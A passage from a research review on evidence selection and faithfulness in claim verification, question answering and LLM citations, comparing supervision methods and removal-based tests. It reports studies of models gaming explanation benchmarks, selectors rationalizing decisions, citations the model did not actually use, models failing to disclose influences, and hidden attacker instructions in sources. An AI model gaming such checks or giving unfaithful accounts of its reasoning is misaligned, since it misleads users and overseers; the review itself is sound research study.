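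The comparison also understates how well the entity chains perform. Zhao and colleagues describe that system as using a large RoBERTa model, but the scores of 64.5 and 66.0 come from a BERT version that used only its single best chain. With RoBERTa as the reader and five chains, Chen and colleagues reached an answer F1 of 74.1 on the test set, about the same as HUG's 73.5.

Smaller versions of the three systems give a closer match on HotpotQA's development set:

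| Training for the selector | Selector's language model | Sentence F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels (Tu and colleagues) | Small BERT | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Entity chains, best five (Chen and colleagues) | Small BERT | 65.6 | 70.3 |
| Answers only (small HUG) | Compressed BERT | 67.1 | 66.8 |

Training on gold labels gives an evidence score 18 points above the next best approach, and the other two approaches score nearly the same. Even the small supervised system selects much better evidence than the large HUG, so model size cannot explain the gap. The chain system's higher answer score may come from its reader, a larger BERT.

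This comparison tests distant supervision with only one rule on one dataset. The selector's best single chain matched the gold sentences only about as well as the rule's own labels did, so a different rule could change the ranking. On MultiRC, Wang and colleagues' selector, trained on revised word-coverage labels, scored 60.8 against human evidence and HUG scored 55.6, but the set-ups differed.

#### The same model with and without gold labels

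Two of the papers trained one model both ways, which removes the differences in size and design:

| Model | Dataset | Sentence F1 with gold labels | Sentence F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues, up to two sentences | FEVER | 91.4 | 83.8 |
| Glockner and colleagues, up to two sentences | MultiRC | 51.4 | 27.5 |
| Atanasova and colleagues, any number | FEVER | 93.9 | 56.1 |
| Atanasova and colleagues, any number | MultiRC | 78.3 | 34.8 |

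Glockner and colleagues' results fit the pattern, with a gap of 8 points on FEVER and 24 on MultiRC. The labels made hardly any difference to the verdict and answer scores. Verdict F1 on FEVER was 91.1 with the labels and 90.6 without, and answer F1 on MultiRC was 65.5 with them and 66.7 without.

Atanasova and colleagues' results fit much less well, because their model lost 38 points on FEVER, where one sentence is usually enough. They suggest that encoding the whole document together spreads information across the sentences, so that without labels every sentence looks about equally important. The same encoding was probably the feature that helped the model most on MultiRC when it had gold labels.

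Using the same model is therefore not a neutral test either, because a design that suits gold labels can be a poor choice for learning from verdicts, and Glockner and colleagues built theirs with verdicts in mind. Scores for models trained without gold labels also vary a good deal between training runs, with standard deviations of about 7 points for both models on MultiRC.

### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

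Results on FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables, partly contradict the idea that the gap grows with the amount of evidence. Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022), in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, gave their model 20 sentences and table cells per claim, of which about four were gold, and left out claims labelled "not enough information".

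The model treats each piece of text as a node in a graph and connects every pair. It then learns which links to block, which pieces to weaken, or both, so that the selected pieces lead to the same verdict as the full set. Si and colleagues trained each version without and with gold evidence labels:

| What the model learns to suppress | Evidence F1 | Exact match | Verdict accuracy | Right verdict with all the evidence |
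|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 80.1 → 80.5 | 45.3 → 48.2 | 85.2 → 85.3 | 41.2 → 43.4 |
| Pieces of text | 70.5 → 84.5 | 38.6 → 56.2 | 82.3 → 81.5 | 33.6 → 47.7 |
| Both | 70.4 → 85.8 | 38.7 → 61.9 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 33.9 → 53.2 |

The best version without gold labels scored less than six points below the best version with them. That gap is smaller than on FEVER, although each claim needs about four times as much evidence. The version without gold labels also beat two older designs that had them, which scored 77.6 and 76.7.

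One reason may be that the task is easier, since about a fifth of the candidates are gold, compared with roughly one sentence in 17 on HotpotQA. F1 also understates the loss for anyone who needs the complete evidence. Gold labels raised the best exact match by nearly 17 points, and the share of claims with both the right verdict and all the evidence by 12.

Gold labels helped much less when the model learned to block links. Si and colleagues explain that these labels mark pieces of text, not the links between them, so they cannot directly train the model to block links. As in the other experiments, gold labels made little difference to the verdicts.

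### How much the tests can distinguish

A dataset can only show a difference between the approaches if some of its evidence is hard to find. In the ERASER version of FEVER, a selector that failed on every claim needing more than one sentence of evidence would lose little more than one point of F1.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, found a similar shortage of difficult claims in nine other datasets. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 claims and kept the 24,100 cases in which it reached the recorded verdict. In most of these cases, the model found a passage that directly stated or contradicted the claim. It combined information from several places much less often.

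One claim is that proper clean-up before inserting a vaginoscope is essential, and the document contains the same sentence word for word. A selector trained in any of the three ways should be able to find it. Another claim is that customers consider a restaurant's food subpar, which the model supported by combining several reviews. Claims like this are a much better test because one bad review is not enough evidence, so the selector has to find several.

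The analysis probably overstates how easy the datasets are. Rao and Callison-Burch discarded about a fifth of the claims because GPT-4o-mini's output didn't match the label, and the discarded claims may include many of the harder ones. They counted 27,988 instances of direct matching, more than the number of claims they kept, so the count can't be converted to a share of claims. Their nine datasets do not include FEVER or HotpotQA.

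The datasets also differ widely. In AggreFact-CNN, a dataset for checking summaries of news articles, about half the claims required combining information. Such claims may cause a disproportionate share of errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model to verify claims, it made errors on 4.6% of all examples because it failed to combine sentences, and on 5.3% because of misleadingly similar wording. An average over a whole dataset can hide this, so evidence scores are more informative when researchers report them separately by the number of sentences needed, as Alt and colleagues did for their rankings.

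### All three approaches with one model

Niu and colleagues' 2020 experiments come closest to a controlled comparison, because they trained the same kind of model on the same data in all three ways. Gold labels did best on both MultiRC and CoQA, followed by rule-made labels and then answers alone. In the HotpotQA comparison between small models, rule-made labels did slightly worse than answers alone.

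No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison with a current language model and scored the evidence. Nayakanti and colleagues' work on contracts covers only two of the three approaches because it did not include a version trained on gold labels.

*CoEM* (2026) measures the effect of adding an evidence reward to an answer reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered each HotpotQA question from 800 documents. With the other training settings matched, adding an evidence reward for each step raised answer F1 from 81.0 to 83.1. Letting the reward for each step also reflect later evidence penalties raised it to 85.5. These scores measure only the answers, so they don't show how much the evidence itself improved.

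Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, compared gold and silver evidence without training a model. They put eight worked examples in GPT-5.5's prompt and varied the evidence in them. For the silver evidence, a language model wrote a short digest of the retrieved passages without access to the verdict or the gold evidence.

| Evidence in the examples | SciFact, sentence F1 | Clinical trials, word-level F1 |
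|---|---|---|
| No examples | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Gold | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Silver | 37.7 | 61.7 |
| Both | 64.8 | 62.2 |

Silver evidence alone did worse than no examples on SciFact but better than gold evidence on the clinical trials. The scoring may explain some of this, because only the SciFact score depends on choosing exactly the sentences an annotator would mark. A digest can teach the model which facts matter without teaching it which sentences those are. Monajatipoor and colleagues did not test examples with a verdict but no evidence on either dataset, so their results do not cover weak supervision.

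## Do the selected sentences show what the model relied on?

A selector can choose exactly the sentences a human would, even if the model didn't rely on them to reach its output. In HotpotQA's jointly trained baseline, the answer doesn't have to depend on the marked sentences, because the evidence and the answer are scored separately in training. For the question about the animal that a reserve protects, such a model could mark the right sentences in both paragraphs, for a sentence F1 of 1.00, but get its answer from the bonobo paragraph alone.

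Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, found such mismatches in this baseline and in a later model with a similar design. Some answers came from sentences the model had not marked, and some marked sentences had nothing to do with the answer. In one case, the model answered correctly but marked an irrelevant sentence and only one of the two gold sentences, leaving out the one that contained the answer. Its evidence F1 was 0.5, although nobody could have checked the answer from the sentences it marked.

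### Removing text and watching the output

The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues includes two tests that can detect this problem by changing the model's input. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original output when it reads the full text x, and let r be the selected text:

- **Sufficiency** is m(x) − m(r), the fall in probability when the model gets only the selected text. A low value is good.
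- **Comprehensiveness** is m(x) − m(x without r), the fall when the selected text is removed. A high value is good.

Suppose three models mark both gold sentences for the Rodney King claim, and each gives "supported" a probability of 0.90 from the full text:

| What the model relies on | Probability, selected text only | Probability, selected text removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
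| The two marked sentences | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Other sentences | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| The wording of the claim | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All three models have a perfect sentence F1. The third also has the best sufficiency, because it would give the same verdict whatever sentences it received. Only its low comprehensiveness indicates that it ignored the selected sentences. But comprehensiveness can also be low for a model that used them, if the remaining text repeats the same fact.

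DeYoung and colleagues also applied the tests to methods that give every word an importance score, removing or keeping between 1% and 50% of the words and averaging the results. One of these methods, LIME, deletes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. In this table, a higher match with human labels is better:

| Words ranked by | FEVER: match, sufficiency, comprehensiveness | MultiRC: match, sufficiency, comprehensiveness |
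|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.235, 0.122, 0.037 | 0.244, 0.052, 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.291, 0.014, 0.212 | 0.208, −0.079, 0.213 |
| Random order | 0.244, 0.122, 0.034 | 0.186, 0.081, 0.029 |

On MultiRC, attention scores matched human-selected evidence better than LIME scores did, but removing the words with the highest attention scores changed the model's predictions little more than removing random words. LIME has an advantage in such tests because it also finds important words by deleting them.

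### The problem with shortened texts

If a model was trained on complete texts, removing words from its input may change its output because the input is now unlike its training data, even if the missing words were unimportant.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to inflate the scores by recognizing shortened texts and changing the model's output only for those. On a dataset of clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2.

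There are several replies to the objection:

- **Compare with random removal.** If removing the selected words has a much larger effect than removing the same number of random words, strangeness alone is an unlikely explanation. DeYoung and colleagues report this comparison.
- **Train on shortened texts.** Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, add randomly shortened texts to the reader's training. They also start from models like BERT, which learned by filling in missing words.
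- **Retrain after each removal.** A method called ROAR does this. The shortened texts are then no longer unfamiliar, but the test is of a new model, which may have learned to use whatever text remained.

The first two are cheap enough to use routinely. None of the three would stop a developer from deliberately inflating the scores.

### Showing the reader only the selection

A pipeline avoids much of this difficulty because its reader never receives the unselected sentences. DeYoung and colleagues call such models "inherently faithful" and don't run the two tests on them. The guarantee covers only whole sentences, and Glockner and colleagues note that their model may not have used everything in the sentence it displays.

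The reader's internal calculations must also exclude the unselected text. Schuff and colleagues' Select & Forget model sets the representations of unselected sentences to zero before it looks for the answer. But the network has already processed the whole text by then, so the representation of a selected sentence can contain information from the others. When they removed up to four unselected sentences, 13.9% of the answers changed, compared with 16.4% for the model they started from. Some of these answers may have changed because the model selected different sentences from the shorter text. Giving a separate reader only the plain text of the selected sentences prevents information from the other sentences from leaking in.

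#### What the selector may have decided

Even when the reader receives only the selected text, the selector's reasons for choosing it remain hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also learned from human labels that people don't mark such words as reasons. It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the reader classifies the review as negative. The reader did rely on "disappointed", but the output would have been positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

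The selector has in effect made the decision first and then chosen text that leads the reader to the same decision. This could also happen with a FEVER claim containing "failed to", if the selector predicts "refuted" from that phrase and then selects a sentence that fits that label.

Glockner and colleagues' model reaches a verdict from each sentence, then displays the sentence that gave the most confident verdict. If one sentence gives "supported" a score of 3.1 and another gives "refuted" a score of 3.0, the user sees only the first and cannot tell that the decision was close.

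Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden decisions by training a separate classifier to predict a model's output from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, the classifier scored 69.1% for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% for FRESH, which trains the selector and reader separately. This shows that the selections contained information about the output that a person looking at the words would probably miss, though it doesn't prove that the readers used the positions.

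Selecting sentences first can also make the model's predictions less accurate. On MultiRC, Lei and colleagues' method made 31% more errors than a similar model that read the full text, though FRESH made no more errors than a full-text model.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify:

1. The reader gives its output from the full text.
2. The selector chooses part of the text.
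3. A program checks that the reader gives the same output from that part alone.

The selector can no longer influence the output, and accuracy doesn't fall. But the check only establishes a form of sufficiency. For the review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", a reader that relied on "horror" might also give a negative verdict from "lacks cohesion" alone, so that phrase would pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this limit and claim only that the selected text supports the output.

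### Which scores predict usefulness?

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores for how closely an answer and its displayed evidence are connected. Both can be computed without human labels, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

The fact-removal score, FARM, compares the effects of removing marked and unmarked sentences:

FARM(k) = c(marked) / (1 + c(unmarked))

Here c is the share of answers that change when up to k sentences of that kind are removed. For the starting model, removing up to four marked sentences changed 77.1% of answers and removing up to four unmarked ones changed 16.4%, so FARM(4) is 0.771 / 1.164 = 0.66.

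The answer-location score, LocA, is I / (A + O), where A is the number of answers, I is the number found in marked sentences and O is the number found in unmarked ones. The score is 1 if every answer is in a marked sentence.

They also tried adding a penalty to the original model's training loss. The penalty is zero if the model gives the correct answer with the gold sentences. The developer sets the penalties for the other three combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong sentences.

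| Model | Joint F1 | Recall of gold sentences | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 85.3 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Select & Forget | 50.7 | 85.5 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Original with the added cost | 49.7 | 93.3 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Select & Forget with the added cost | 49.0 | 92.0 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

By joint F1, HotpotQA's usual measure, every change made the model worse. By the new scores, every change made it better.

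Schuff and colleagues asked 40 people to judge whether answers to 25 HotpotQA questions were correct, to find out which scores matched people's experience. Each participant saw the answers and evidence from one of the first three models in the table, or the human annotations. Compared with the original model, Select & Forget raised the share of correct judgements by 9.2% and the added loss term raised it by 10.8%. Participants also accepted 9.3% fewer wrong answers with Select & Forget and 6.4% fewer with the added loss term.

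Ranking the three models by joint F1 gave exactly the reverse of their ranking by correct judgements. Answer F1 was highest for the model that misled people most often. FARM(4) and LocA were both lowest for the model whose wrong answers people accepted most often, and highest for the one whose wrong answers they accepted least often.

These results are good evidence that joint F1 can mislead, but weak evidence for the new scores. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random score would exactly match or reverse a human ranking one time in three. A model can also raise LocA by marking more sentences, and would get the highest possible score by marking all of them. The added loss term led the model to mark more sentences, and its precision against the gold sentences fell from 78.0 to 66.8. People may have judged its answers better simply because they had more to read, as the students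 in Alt and colleagues' study did when they could continue down a ranked list.

### Training a selector to pass the test

A supervised selector can learn from a removal test and human labels together. Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023), in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, start with a trained verdict model and leave it unchanged. They then train two selectors, one for sentences and one for words within them, using a loss with several parts:

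- **Fidelity** is the distance between the verdict model's scores for the full text and for the selected text. If the scores for two verdicts are 2.0 and −1.0 with the full text and 1.8 and −0.9 with the selection, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22.
- **Consistency** encourages the word selector to choose words from the selected sentences.
- **Sentence salience** trains the sentence selector on gold labels.
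- **Word salience** trains the word selector on silver labels, which a program calculates from how strongly each word affects the verdict model.
- **A length penalty** keeps the number of selected words small.

On HoVer, the verdict model was right for 80.0% of claims when given the full text and 77.0% when given the selected words. The selected sentences had an F1 of 93.8 against human labels, about the same as a supervised pipeline's 94.3.

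The fidelity term tests whether the selected sentences are sufficient, but the loss doesn't test what happens when they are removed. The verdict model is already fixed, so the gold labels can't change what it relies on. They can only change which sentences the selector displays, which could make the selection more plausible but less faithful.

When Si and colleagues left out the gold labels, the average distance between scores got worse on HoVer (from 0.23 to 0.35) and LIAR-PLUS (from 0.27 to 0.31) but improved on PolitiHop (from 0.32 to 0.26). Human labels therefore helped the selector find text that preserved the verdict on the first two datasets and hindered it on the third. Si and colleagues regard the need for these labels as a limitation of their method.

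### Language models that cite sources

The citations a language model adds to its answer may also fail to show what it relied on. For example, the model can recall a fact about two drugs from its training and then cite a document that happens to confirm it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses this example to distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model used.

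#### ContextCite: estimating each sentence's effect

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the citations that a model writes and measure which sentences affected its answer:

1. A program removes a random half, on average, of the sentences in the source text.
2. It calculates the probability that the model would still write the original statement.
3. It repeats this, typically 32 times.
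4. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the statement from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Because of this sparsity, 32 runs were enough for a text with 98 sentences, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs.

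Random removal also handles repeated facts better. Suppose the log-odds of a statement are 2 if the model has the information it needs and −2 if not, and that only sentences A and B matter:

| Situation | Average log-odds with A | Average log-odds without A | Weight of A | Effect of removing only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both sentences are needed | 0 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

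Removing only A would make a repeated fact look unimportant, whereas the linear model gives it a positive weight. But the weights are the same in both rows, so a user can't tell from them whether one sentence would be enough or both are necessary.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the statement's probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on questions and news summaries. Attention weights did nearly as well with one language model and poorly with another. ContextCite also finds text that misled the model. When an attacker had hidden instructions in the source, it ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. Its main drawback is that 32 extra runs take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer.

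#### SelfCite: training on the effect of removal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to train a model to write better citations. For a statement s, a source text C and cited sentences E, the reward adds two terms:

[log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without E)] + [log p(s | E) − log p(s | C)]

The first is comprehensiveness and the second is sufficiency with its sign reversed, both measured in logarithms. Adding the two cancels the terms for the full text and leaves log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E). If the model gives the statement a probability of 0.72 from the cited sentences alone and 0.08 from the rest of the text, the reward is log 9, or 2.20.

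Chuang and colleagues applied this to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to cite from silver labels. For every statement, the model wrote ten possible citations and a program kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement:

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
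| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| Model trained on silver citations | 73.8 |
| The same, best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| The same, trained on the preferred citations | 77.9 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

Training on the reward introduced its own shortcut, because the preferred citations were slightly longer and the model learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, average citation length rose from about 84 tokens to 153, and citation F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished them from the preferred ones. F1 then rose to 71.5.

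The reward measures how much the model's statement depends on the cited sentences, but the table measures whether those sentences support the statement. The table therefore shows that rewarding dependence can produce citations that are more useful for checking, but not that the citations became more faithful. The comparison also disadvantages ContextCite, because it looks for what the model used, even if that doesn't support the statement.

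#### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a source has little effect if the model can give the same answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that this limited comprehensiveness for every method tested.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) therefore edits the source instead of shortening it. For the Emily Beecham question, a program could change "March 19, 2017" to another date wherever it appears. The model's answer then shows whether it used the text, which gives the new date, or relied on memory, which gives the old one. Because the edited text is complete, the test avoids the problem with shortened inputs. It works only when the answer contains a value that can be changed, and a model might detect that the new date is false and not use it.

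Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers cited no more faithfully than the model they came from, and one did slightly worse. The reward doesn't depend on the citation, so these agents have the same weakness as models that learn to select evidence from answers alone.

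In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train models to report directly whether they relied on outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. They ask a model a question with the information, then four more times without it. They count the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer at first but at most once in the four repeats, and as not influential if it gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

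They scored models by the average of two rates: how often a model named information that had influenced its answer, and how often it left out information that had not. Guessing gives 0.50. When the information was a user's suggestion, eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of them rarely named a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named 71% of such suggestions, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

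Zhou and colleagues then trained each of four smaller open models on its own answers, replacing only the final line that states what the answer relied on. The models' scores rose from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning didn't have this effect. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in the final answer that users see. Training only on user suggestions made reports about other kinds of information less accurate.

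A model that passes this test may still give a person nothing to check. If it produces a memorized date for the second-season premiere of Emily Beecham's series, it has relied on none of the supplied text. An accurate report would then cite no sentences, but a person who wants to verify the date still needs sentences 1, 2, 4 and 6.
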